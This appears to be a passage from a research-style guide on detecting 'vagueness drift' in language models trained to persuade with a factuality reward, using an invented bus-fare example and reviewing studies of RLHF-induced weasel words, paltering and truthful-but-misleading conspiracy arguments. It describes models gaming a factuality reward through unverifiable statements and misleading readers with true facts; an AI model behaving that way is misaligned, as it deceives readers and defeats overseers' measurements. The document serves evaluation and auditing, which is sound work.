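> Bus fares in Northgate rose by 10% last year. Experts agree that high fares keep children out of school. In the council's trial of free passes, attendance rose by 3%. One in five parents here has kept a child at home because of the fare. A free pass would save a family £380 a year for each child. Free travel makes a big difference to learning. If the council had acted in 2020, hundreds more pupils would have finished school. Attendance will climb again once every child has a pass. It is shameful that the council scrapped the trial to pay for a car park.

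Suppose the council publishes its fares and the results of the trial. A child's single fare is £1 and the school year has 190 days, so a return journey every school day costs £380 a year. Nobody has surveyed the parents. The trial ended because its grant ran out, although the council built a car park in the same year.

The last sentence of the message contains two statements, a claim about the council's motive and a judgement of it. The VeriScore column shows the most likely result of applying VeriScore's written rules, but a language model following them might choose differently.

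| Statement | Sorted by hand | Sorted by VeriScore's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fares rose by 10% | Checkable, true | Extracted, supported |
| 2. Experts agree about high fares | Uncheckable: no expert named | Skipped: no specific event or state |
| 3. Attendance rose by 3% in the trial | Checkable, true | Extracted, supported |
| 4. One in five parents has kept a child at home | Uncheckable: no evidence exists | Extracted, inconclusive |
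| 5. A pass would save £380 a year | Checkable, true | Skipped as a hypothetical |
| 6. Free travel makes a big difference | Uncheckable: no size or measure | Skipped as an opinion |
| 7. Hundreds more would have finished school | Uncheckable: counterfactual | Skipped as a hypothetical |
| 8. Attendance will climb again | Uncheckable: no date or amount | Skipped: has not happened |
| 9. The council scrapped the trial to pay for a car park | Checkable, false | Skipped as part of an opinion |
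| 10. The decision was shameful | Uncheckable: value judgement | Skipped as an opinion |

Sorting by hand gives four checkable statements out of ten. Three of the four are true, so the accuracy is 75%. VeriScore's rules produce three claims, and the search supports two of them and is inconclusive on the third. The accuracy is 67% if the developer counts the inconclusive claim as unsupported and 100% if the developer drops it.

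The scores of 75% and 67% are close, but only statements 1 and 3 count towards both. VeriScore lowers the persuader's score for the survey that nobody carried out, and leaves out both the correct calculation of the savings and the false accusation against the council.

VeriScore might still extract the accusation. If it kept the motive in the claim and found the council's explanation, accuracy would fall to 50%. A tool that split sentences more finely might extract two claims, that the council ended the trial and that it built a car park. Both are true, so the false accusation would raise accuracy from 67% to 80%.

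The persuader's easiest way to raise its score is to change "one in five parents" to "many parents". VeriScore would then probably find only two claims, both true, and report 100%. Sorting by hand would still give four checkable statements out of ten and 75% accuracy, because the invented statistic was already uncheckable. An auditor who had noted why each statement was uncheckable would see that statement 4 used to lack only evidence and now also lacks detail.

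## Detecting drift during training

Detecting drift requires comparing models that differ only in their reward, because a persuader may write vaguely for reasons other than the factuality reward. Sorting the claims in one message by hand shows how much of it a fact-checker could verify or refute, but not whether that reward made it vague.

### Three models on the same issues

The developer compares the starting model, before any training to persuade, with two trained copies of it. One copy is trained on belief change alone and the other on belief change plus the factuality reward, with the same issues, simulated listener and number of training steps. All three models then write messages of the same length, arguing for the same positions on issues that neither copy was trained on.

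The developer should also save copies of each model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training, because the timing of a change helps to identify its cause. If the reward is claim-level accuracy, vagueness should spread late in training, when few false claims are left and doubtful ones no longer raise the reward. A flat penalty gives no reason to expect this delay. Some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models became much less honest and then recovered, which a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would have missed. Their runs near the threshold also ended differently under the same settings, so one run of each kind is not enough.

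The figures below are invented. Each row gives the average number of true, false and uncheckable statements in messages of 20 statements.

| Model | True | False | Uncheckable | Claim-level accuracy | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12 | 3 | 5 | 80% | 75% |
| Persuasion only | 11 | 5 | 4 | 69% | 80% |
| Persuasion plus factuality | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 69% to 90%. The factuality reward removed four false claims per message, but it also removed two true ones and added six uncheckable statements. Deleting only four false claims per message from the persuasion-only model's output would have raised accuracy to 92% and kept all 11 true claims.

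Totals still don't show what happened to any particular claim. They would be the same if the joint model blurred four false claims and two true ones, or if it corrected two false claims and blurred two other false ones and four true ones. The auditor can tell these cases apart by pairing the two trained models' messages on each issue and checking whether the joint model repeats, corrects, drops or blurs each false claim the persuasion-only model made.

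A drop in the checkable share from 80% to 50% would be obvious in a few dozen messages. A smaller drift, from four uncheckable statements in a 20-statement message to five, takes about 1,090 statements (55 messages) per model to detect with the usual 80% probability, assuming the statements are independent. Statements in the same message tend to resemble each other, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to about 160 messages.

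The auditor should count claims with a different extraction tool from the one that supplies the reward, since training gives the persuader many chances to find what the reward's tool overlooks. People should also sort a random sample without knowing which model wrote each item. The reward itself is a poor guide. When Amatya and colleagues scored models with the rewards that had trained them, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. They concluded that such rewards favor length, format or brevity rather than factuality.

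### Why the persuasion-only model is needed

Training a model to please people can make its language vaguer even when no fact-checker is involved. The best evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that aims to influence people with no regard for whether it is true.

The researchers' main test was a simulated online shop with 1,200 scenarios. The assistant had information about the features of three products, while the customer could see only their prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewarded the assistant for satisfying the customer. Before RLHF, Llama 3 claimed that a product had the requested feature in 20.9% of cases where its information didn't cover that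 feature and 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it. After RLHF, the rates were 84.5% and 67.9%.

Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each reply contained any of four forms of bullshit. The researchers then estimated how much each form affected the outcome of the customer's decision, holding the other three constant. Negative numbers mean a worse outcome.

| Form | Definition | Increase after RLHF | Effect on outcome before RLHF | Effect on outcome after RLHF |
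|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text without substance | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Ambiguous phrases, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | Partial truths that mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Of these, weasel words are the most like the vague statements that escape a fact-checker. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the information on two models didn't specify the screen type. Before training, the assistant said so. After training, it said the two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality", which no product sheet could refute.

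If a developer had added a factuality reward to this training and compared the result only with the starting model, the whole increase in weasel words would have looked like drift. Comparing with the persuasion-only model prevents this mistake. It also keeps the auditor from underestimating drift when the reward for belief change increases the number of checkable claims, as the work by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests it may. In the invented example, uncheckable statements rise from five to ten when measured against the untrained model, but from four to ten when measured against the persuasion-only model, which isolates the effect of the factuality reward.

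The figure for unverified claims is less relevant to drift than its name suggests, because it includes precise claims that can be checked. For example, one trained assistant told a customer that all three microwave ovens had a quick-start button, although the information on one of them didn't mention it. Training for approval therefore increased both vagueness and bold unsupported claims, and a factuality reward would discourage only the bold claims.

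The increases were smaller elsewhere. Weasel words rose by 9.9% on 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants and by 9.8% on political questions. Models without this extra training already used them often in political answers. The judge found them in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to one set of political questions and 83% of GPT-4o mini's. A political persuader may therefore start with a low checkable share, and only a comparison between models can show whether training lowered it further. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and satisfying a customer differs from changing someone's mind, so the increases may not be the same size in newer models trained to persuade.

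### Which forms did harm

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became the most harmful form after training, and its effect on customers' decisions nearly doubled. Unverified claims stayed about as harmful as before. Weasel words did a little harm before training and no measurable harm afterwards. A persuader that drifts into vague language may therefore do less damage than one that drifts into paltering.

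There are two reasons to doubt that vagueness is harmless. A customer who asks whether a television has a certain feature and hears that it "might" has good reason to be suspicious, but someone listening to a political argument has seldom asked for a specific fact. The judge's labels for weasel words were also the least reliable of the four, and random errors in a label push its estimated effect towards zero.

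Paltering needs its own count because the other counts cannot detect it. If the Northgate persuader wrote "The council ended the trial in the same year that it built a car park", a checker would mark the claim true. Accuracy and the checkable share would both look good, although the sentence suggests a false conclusion about the council's motive. One way to look for paltering is to give a grader all the relevant facts, including the expired grant, and ask whether the message left out one that would change a reader's conclusion.

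### Graders and human agreement

Liang and colleagues also tested how well people recognise the four forms. They recruited 1,200 participants and had ten judge each form in each of 30 replies. The judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

The automatic judge matched the majority of the ten on 90% of replies for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words and 70% for the other two forms. Most replies contained weasel words, so a judge that labelled at random with the same frequencies would have matched the majority on that form about 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21 for weasel words and 0.80 for unverified claims.

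The majority verdict is also a weak standard when people barely agree with one another. If agreement between individuals is 0.03, the usual formula for pooling raters gives ten of them a combined reliability of roughly 0.24, compared with 0.69 if agreement is 0.18. The judge matched people perfectly wherever at least 80% of them agreed, but those were the easy cases. In a follow-up with 300 participants, 89% to 96% of individual judgments endorsed the judge's verdicts, but the participants had read the judge's reasoning first, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced them.

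The participants in the main study read a definition and judged one whole reply each, in about five minutes. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, who practised and sorted individual sentences, reached an alpha of 0.72. An auditor should therefore ask a grader narrow questions about one statement at a time, such as whether it names the study, rather than whether a whole message is evasive. It also makes sense to test the grader against trained annotators and report its agreement separately for each type of uncheckable statement.

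A grader with modest accuracy can still detect drift if it makes errors at the same rate on every model's messages. If it misses a fifth of the vague statements from both trained models, the measured difference between them shrinks by a fifth. Errors that depend on writing style are a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words in their judge's instructions, and a judge that follows those instructions closely would penalise a model for expressing honest doubt.

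### Hedge and vagueness detectors

The detector that takes the least compute is a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes one with words such as "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and any form of "seem" or "appear". A match doesn't count if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it. A language model can detect hedges more flexibly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a small Gemini model to extract hedges and checked the results against 300 samples they had annotated by hand. The model found every hedge, and 97% of those it marked were correct.

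Neither method would detect most of the drift that matters here. The Northgate message with ten statements contains none of the words on the list, although six are uncheckable. "Experts agree that high fares keep children out of school" expresses no doubt. Counting hedges helps separate open hedging from confident vagueness, but a persuader may still be drifting even if its number of hedges stays constant.

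A vagueness classifier detects missing detail. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of tools for finding misleading environmental claims, describes a dataset of paragraphs from company reports, each labeled specific or non-specific. A specific paragraph gives clear, tangible details about the firm's goals, actions or events. Another dataset covers tweets that raise environmental concerns without committing the company to anything. An auditor could train a similar classifier on persuasive messages, preferably on single sentences. Labeling whole paragraphs could hide drift, because one exact figure might make a paragraph specific even if the rest was vague.

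### Detectors of evasive answers

Researchers have tested evasion detectors more thoroughly. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which systems classified answers from interviews with US presidents. The first task was to label each answer as a clear reply, a clear refusal to reply, or ambivalent. The second was to sort answers into nine types, such as dodging, deflecting or answering in general terms. Systems were scored by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms on each label and averages across labels, with a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.89 on the first task and 0.68 on the second.

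The results are somewhat generous because the organisers accepted any annotator's label as correct. Human annotators also found vague answers hardest to classify. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.97 on whether an answer was a clear reply or a refusal, but only 0.43 on whether it was general or implied the answer indirectly. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) describes the third-placed system, which confused clear replies with ambivalent ones in 46 of its 53 errors on the development set. Its error rate was 11.2% where annotators were unanimous and 32.9% where they were split.

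Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, built a similar detector for company executives' answers to financial analysts. Their model scored 84.9% on three levels of evasion, about the same as much larger commercial models. Two of its faults would matter in an audit:

- About half of its 152 errors labelled a direct answer as partly evasive, typically because of hedging. For example, it marked down an executive who said "We do expect it to occur soon" when asked whether something would still happen.
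- When analysts asked for a number, it tended to accept an answer that listed specific actions without giving one. Human annotators called such answers partly evasive.

The first fault would make a more cautious persuader look evasive, and the second might let a persuader pass after it replaced its figures with lively descriptions. Changing the grader model between checkpoints could also produce an apparent drift. On 3,645 answers where two models had disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured "direct" in 53% of cases, while GPT-5.2 favoured the middle category in 57%.

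These tools assess an answer to a question, but a persuader's message often isn't a reply to one. The auditor can therefore have a scripted listener follow each message with a question such as "Which studies?" or "How large was the gain?" and run the detector on the reply. If the joint model gives clear answers less often than the persuasion-only model, that supports the evidence from sorting statements. If it answers clearly when asked, the vagueness may affect only listeners who don't ask.

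### The verifiability approach

Psychologists who study lying have a measure much like the checkable share. In the verifiability approach, they assume that liars want to sound detailed but avoid details that an investigator could check, such as the name of a witness or a purchase by credit card. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, asked 38 people to write about their last half hour, some truthfully and some not. Liars gave fewer checkable details and about the same number of uncheckable ones. The count of checkable details classified 79% of the writers correctly, compared with 71% for the ratio of checkable to uncheckable details and 63% for the total number of details. Each step between these figures is a difference of only three writers.

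Later work supports the main finding but with a smaller effect. A meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, of 20 comparisons with 1,532 people finds that truth tellers give more checkable details than liars by 0.42 standard deviations. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) puts the difference at 0.49 and finds no evidence that liars add uncheckable details. It also reports a smaller effect when people had an incentive to appear credible, which a persuader always has.

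A difference of 0.49 is too small to judge a single statement. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the best cut-off classifies about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) argues that verbal methods are not ready for police work partly for this reason, because an interviewer needs to know whether one person is lying now. Auditing a training run is easier because the auditor compares averages, and about 66 messages from each model would usually be enough to detect a difference this size.

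The total amount of detail can distort a comparison of checkable details. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated an earlier experiment in which some participants stole an exam and then denied it. The difference in checkable details between truth-tellers and liars was 0.49, less than half the original 1.14, while the difference in all details was 0.80. The liars may have given fewer checkable details because they said less overall. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't match a model's outputs for length could mistake brevity for vagueness.

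The interview technique may be more useful than the count. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, reports that asking people to include details an investigator can check widens the gap between truth tellers and liars to 0.80, because truth tellers have more such details to add. An auditor could give all three models the same request. A persuader that has learned to leave out facts may supply them when asked, while one that lacks them will have little to add. This would show whether the vagueness comes from leaving out facts or lacking them, though nobody seems to have tried it on persuaders.

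### Asking the model how sure it is

To tell an honest hedge from an evasive one, the auditor can ask the model how confident it is in a specific version of the statement.

Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times. Liu and Cohan define it as

confidence = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict the statement)/(number of sampled answers).

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares this figure with the statement's *decisiveness*, meaning how confident its wording sounds to a reader. The smaller the gap, the more faithful the wording. Current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this measure where 1 is perfect, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

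These measures miss vague claims for the same reason a fact-checker does. Hardly any sampled answer would contradict "Studies show large gains in attendance", so the model would appear almost certain of it, and the confident wording would look faithful. The auditor therefore has to test specific versions of the claim, such as the most precise statement the evidence could support and the figure readers take from the vague sentence. The auditor can find that figure by asking a few readers.

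Suppose readers take "large gains" to mean at least 20%. The auditor asks the persuader 20 times, outside the persuasive conversation, how much attendance rose in the Northgate trial. If 18 answers are 3%, the true figure, the persuader's confidence in 3% is 0.9 and its confidence in a gain of at least 20% is close to 0. "Large gains" is then evasive because it suggests a larger figure than the one the model gives when asked. If the answers range from 1% to 15%, the model has no reliable estimate. "The trial may have helped, but I don't know by how much" would then be honest, while "Studies show large gains" would still be evasive because it hides the uncertainty.

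Hedge words alone can't replace this test. Liu and Cohan used 11 question sets to estimate how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge. Their estimates for GPT-5 had an average error of 0.11 within one set and 0.26 when applied to another. The order of the hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but for most models much of that consistency came from including unhedged sentences. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is surer when it writes "probably" than when it writes "may".

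The persuader may also be unreliable when asked about its own claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* found that later checkpoints were worse at recognising the same fabricated claims, and that models made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. The auditor should therefore question the model outside the role and ask the starting model the same questions. If the starting model gives the 3% figure and the trained one no longer does, training has affected more than its style. A consistent answer can still be wrong, so this test measures only whether a message reflects what the model believes, and the fact-checker still has to check whether the message is true.

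Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index is a related measure, defined as 1 minus the strength of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its explicit claims. It rose by 0.285 after training for approval. The index requires yes-or-no claims, so it suits confident falsehoods better than generalities.

### False alarms

The checkable share can fall for reasons other than drift, the simplest being that messages get shorter. Suppose every message contains three uncheckable statements, split between an opening appeal and a closing plea, and the rest are checkable. The checkable share is then 85% in a message of 20 statements and 70% in a message of ten, even though the model argues in the same way. Training for accuracy often shortens answers, so the auditor should check for this by asking the persuasion-only model for messages of the joint model's length. If the difference in checkable share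 disappears, the joint model's messages have become shorter but not vaguer.

**Harder topics.** Even an honest persuader will make fewer checkable claims about issues with little evidence. If the share of checkable claims is 80% on well-documented issues and 40% on others, the overall share falls from 60% to 50% when the proportion of well-documented issues drops from a half to a quarter. This can happen when a developer introduces difficult issues late in training and measures the share on the training messages. Measuring it on a fixed set of test issues prevents this. The auditor should also report results separately for issues with much and little evidence, since drift is likely to appear first where evidence is scarce.

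A model may also make fewer checkable claims because it has become better calibrated and avoids claims it is unsure of, which may be what the developer wanted. The auditor can use the confidence test to distinguish this from drift, by grouping specific claims by the starting model's confidence and comparing how often each trained model states them. Suppose the persuasion-only model states 80% of the relevant claims in which the starting model has at least 0.9 confidence. If the joint model also states about 80% of these but fewer of the doubtful ones, it has become more careful. If it states only 50% of them and writes generalities in place of the rest, it is withholding facts that it probably knows. A careful model should also admit its doubt, so the auditor should check whether the model has replaced the doubtful claims with open hedges or with sentences that sound just as certain.

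## Judging how truthful the messages are

An auditor who has found drift still has to work out how it affected the messages' truthfulness. How much claim-level accuracy overstates truthfulness depends on what share of the statements can be checked and how many of the uncheckable ones are true. The auditor can bound this error before investigating any of the uncheckable statements.

### Bounds on the share of true statements

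As before, let S be the number of true claims in a message and F the number of false ones. Let U be the number of uncheckable statements and N the total, S + F + U. The auditor wants to know what share of all N statements is true. That share is lowest if every uncheckable statement is false and highest if every one is true, so it lies between

S/N and (S + U)/N.

The table applies these bounds to the invented messages of 20 statements from the three models.

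| Model | Claim-level accuracy | Lowest possible share true | Highest possible share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Persuasion only | 69% | 55% | 75% |
| Persuasion plus factuality | 90% | 45% | 95% |

Accuracy is 21 points higher with the factuality reward than without it. But depending on how many of the uncheckable statements are true, the share of true statements could be anywhere from 55% to 75% for the persuasion-only model, where 20% of statements are uncheckable, and from 45% to 95% for the joint model, where 50% are. The joint model's share might therefore be 40 points higher or 30 points lower, so the accuracy score alone isn't enough to conclude that the reward made the persuader more truthful. The Italian MPs are an extreme case. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 78% after the verdicts, but about 97 in 100 of their statements were uncheckable, so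 the share that was true could have been anywhere from roughly 2% to 99% both before and after.

Comparing two models' bounds can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the factuality reward only taught the persuader to delete four false claims. Its messages would then contain 11 true claims, one false claim and four uncheckable statements, so between 69% and 94% of the statements would be true. This range overlaps with the persuasion-only model's 55% to 75%, but the shorter messages are certainly more truthful because the four uncheckable statements are the same in both sets. The auditor should therefore match the two models' messages issue by issue and treat only the uncheckable statements that differ as unknown.

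### Checking the natural reading

To narrow the bounds, the auditor can draw a random sample of uncheckable statements, rewrite each one as a specific claim and check that. The rewritten version should be the statement's *natural reading*, meaning the most specific claim that an ordinary reader would take from it. If a share *u* of the rewritten statements turns out to be true, the estimated share of true statements in the whole message is

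(S + *u*U)/N.

Suppose 40% of the rewritten statements are true for both models. The persuasion-only model's share is then (11 + 1.6)/20, or 63%, and the joint model's is (9 + 4)/20, or 65%. The 21-point gain in accuracy has shrunk to two points. Claim-level accuracy overstates the estimate by

(U/N) × (accuracy − *u*),

which is about 6 points for the persuasion-only model and 25 for the joint model. Drift enlarges both factors, since it adds uncheckable statements and raises the accuracy of the claims that remain.

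Using the same 40% for both models is convenient but probably wrong, because many of the joint model's vague statements started out as false claims. Suppose it blurred four false claims and two true ones, and the natural readings recover the original claims. Its ten uncheckable statements are then those six plus the four that the persuasion-only model also made, of which 1.6 are true on average. Adding the two true claims it blurred gives 3.6 true statements out of ten, and the estimate for the whole message is 63%, the same as for the persuasion-only model. The two estimates will always match if training has only blurred claims, because rewriting undoes the blurring. A higher estimate for the joint model is a sign that it corrected or deleted some of its false claims.

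The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 rewritten statements from each model, the estimated difference between the models is uncertain by about five points either way, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,400 statements from each. An error in *u* matters more for the joint model, which has more uncheckable statements, so the auditor should take a larger share of the sample from it.

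Rewriting helps only if a statement lacks detail. "One in five parents here has kept a child at home because of the fare" is already specific, but it can't be checked if nobody has surveyed the parents. Such statements have to count as unknown in the bounds unless the persuader can name a source. Pure value judgements are neither true nor false in the relevant sense, so the auditor can leave them out of N. Reporting their number separately is safer, since a persuader could otherwise hide weak evidence behind moral appeals.

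The ten-statement Northgate message shows how the correction works. Suppose that the few studies of fares and attendance disagree, that pupils' marks did not change during the trial, and that about 30 Northgate pupils a year leave school without finishing.

| Uncheckable statement | Natural reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that high fares keep children out of school | Most researchers who have studied the question find that higher fares lower attendance | False: the studies disagree |
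| One in five parents has kept a child at home | Already specific | Unknown: nobody has asked the parents |
| Free travel makes a big difference to learning | Pupils' marks rise noticeably when travel is free | False: marks did not change |
| Hundreds more pupils would have finished school | At least 200 more would have finished since 2020 | False: only about 180 did not finish |
| Attendance will climb again | Attendance will be higher in the first year of free passes than in the year before | Probably true: it rose in the trial |
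| Scrapping the trial was shameful | None | Left out as a value judgement |

Hand sorting found three true claims and one false one in this message, an accuracy of 75%. Without the value judgement, the bounds on its accuracy are 33% and 89%. After rewriting, four of the nine remaining statements are true, four are false and one is unknown, so the bounds are 44% and 56%.

### Who decides what a vague statement means

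The corrected figure depends on how the auditor rewrites the statements. An auditor who expects drift may choose strong readings, which are more often false, while a developer who hopes for a good result may choose weak ones. Using a language model to rewrite them saves time but doesn't settle which reading is right.

A better method is to show the whole message to people who haven't seen the evidence and ask what they took from it, for example how large they think the gain in attendance was. The auditor then treats the median answer as the natural reading. These readers shouldn't know which model wrote the message. The question should also be narrow, because people often disagree on broad ones, as Liang and colleagues found with weasel words. If half the readers take "large gains" to mean 5% and the other half 30%, the sentence has no single natural reading, and the auditor should report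 the results for both readings.

A more basic objection is that vague statements commit the speaker to less. A persuader that writes "large gains" has not claimed a 20% gain, and it seems unfair to penalize it for a figure it never gave. Claimify drops ambiguous sentences for much the same reason.

The objection is a good one if the aim is to decide whether the persuader lied. It has less force if the aim is to measure how well informed readers are afterwards, because a reader who now believes in a 20% gain is equally wrong whether the persuader stated the figure or only suggested it. Judging messages by their natural reading also doesn't count against honest caution, since readers should take "the trial may have helped a little" as a weak claim, which the 3% rise supports.

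The auditor can also check each statement twice, once on its natural reading and once on the weakest reading its wording allows. "Studies show large gains" is true if it means only that attendance rose, but false if it means a rise of at least 20%. If a statement passes only on the weakest reading, the auditor can record it as misleading instead of false. The joint model scores 65% on the natural reading and 95%, its upper bound, if all ten vague statements pass on the weakest reading. Reporting both figures shows how much of the apparent truthfulness depends on a generous reading.

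### True claims for a false conclusion

If every statement were checkable and true, the bounds would meet at 100%, but readers could still be misled, as experiments on conspiracy theories show. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so a model that argued for one was nearly always arguing for a false conclusion.

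In the second experiment, with 814 people, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the third, with 818 people, the researchers removed that permission and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A checker with web search scored the model's claims from 0 to 100. When the model argued for the theories, the average score rose from 67.5 to 85.6, not far below the 89.9 it reached when arguing against them. The share of claims rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points.

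That figure understates how well the truthful arguments worked, because it includes the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between seven and eight points, 64% of the effect it had when free to invent evidence.

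Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering. It could no longer fabricate evidence, but it could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The researchers distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion, and suspect that the two are only weakly related. Belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the truthful conversations. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact and did not count instances of paltering, and some false claims remained.

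The average truthfulness score cannot show whether the model also became vaguer when instructed to be truthful. The researchers' software sorted claims into six categories and scored only the specific, verifiable ones, which left out "under-specified generalities". In the fourth experiment, the software extracted 60,979 claims, and the researchers had 31,769 of them checked. The number of checkable claims about the theory hardly changed between the second and third experiments (12.6 and 12.0 per conversation), and neither did the length of the model's messages, which is weak evidence against a large shift toward vagueness. But these averages combine arguments for and against the theories. The stored categories should make it possible to compare the share of generalities with and without the instruction to be truthful.

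The fourth experiment used newer models, which again had permission to invent evidence. The table adds the two GPT-4o results for comparison.

| Model arguing for the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
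| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, but people's belief in the theories rose more after talking to Claude. An auditor who ranked these two models by the accuracy of their individual claims would have ranked the one that misled people more first. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that accurate claims mislead better than false ones. GPT-5.2 seems to be the exception because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories.

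### The same facts with a different emphasis

A model can mislead even when it is given a fixed set of facts. For *JANUS* (2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou wrote 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law, in which someone has to make a decision. Each scenario came with six facts, three for the decision and three against. Twelve models or model settings summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution with a goal, such as signing up more families for an insurance plan. Both prompts gave the same facts in the same order.

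When the models had an aim, they still mentioned 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% under neutral instructions, but they changed the order and wording. The chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. On a scale from −1 (wording that hurts the institution's aim) to 1 (wording that helps it), the average moved 0.20 points towards the aim, and it moved in that direction for all 12.

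In the insurance scenario, the neutral summary gave the family's maximum yearly cost as $8,900 and included a warning that costs could be unpredictable. The summary written with an aim gave the maximum as "just $8,900" and described the plan's near-total lack of out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net". Both summaries would have passed a check of the figure alone.

Giannouris and colleagues also tested whether people notice the difference. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which, and judged whether either gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. They chose the summary with an aim in 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the most distortion and in 14% on the 25 with the least. The scores therefore seem to measure something people recognise as misleading, though the test had only two annotators and left out pairs with intermediate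 scores.

The results are less informative about vagueness. The models dropped few of the numbers they were given, but only about one in six of the favourable facts and one in four of the unfavourable ones contained a number. The experiment also didn't train any of the models with a factuality reward. In two small models, adding an instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any of them cut the shift in wording by almost two thirds. The auditor can use the same paired design by giving the persuader a fixed set of facts and comparing its message with a neutral summary of them.

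### Checking the whole message

A claim-by-claim check misses the relations between claims, so the obvious alternative is to judge the message as a whole. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A language model split each summary into events, shuffled them and rewrote the story as if they had happened in the new order. Every event was still true, but the new order implied different causes.

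The researchers measured how often an evaluator scored the honest version above a reordered one, where 50% is chance. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, did so 50.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which read the whole text alongside the source, did so 64.2% of the time, the best of the existing methods. The language models in this test are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but FActScore's result follows from its design.

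Zheng and colleagues then built a tool called DoveScore that also checks the order of events. It separates events from stable facts, checks both kinds, and calculates

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where α is the proportion of events among the facts, E the share of events that are true, D the share of stable facts that are true, and O the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose the Northgate trial ended in March, attendance fell in May and the council built the car park in October. A persuader puts the car park first, then the end of the trial, then the fall in attendance, and adds two true facts about fares. Two of the three pairs of events are out of order, so O is 1/3, and α is 3/5. Although every claim is true, the score is 0.6 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.60.

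DoveScore reached 65.3%, barely more than GPT-4o mini's 64.2%, and did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on the subtlest reorderings. It also covers only one way of misleading with true statements. Persuasive messages often don't tell a story, and a persuader can imply that the council closed the trial to pay for a car park without getting any dates wrong.

Omissions are harder still, because a checker has to notice something that isn't in the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test on clinical notes written by AI. In 87 notes, a panel had confirmed that an important fact was missing. Even with the complete transcript to compare against, the paper's checking system flagged only 45 of the 87, and 34 of those flags named a fact that matched the panel's finding.

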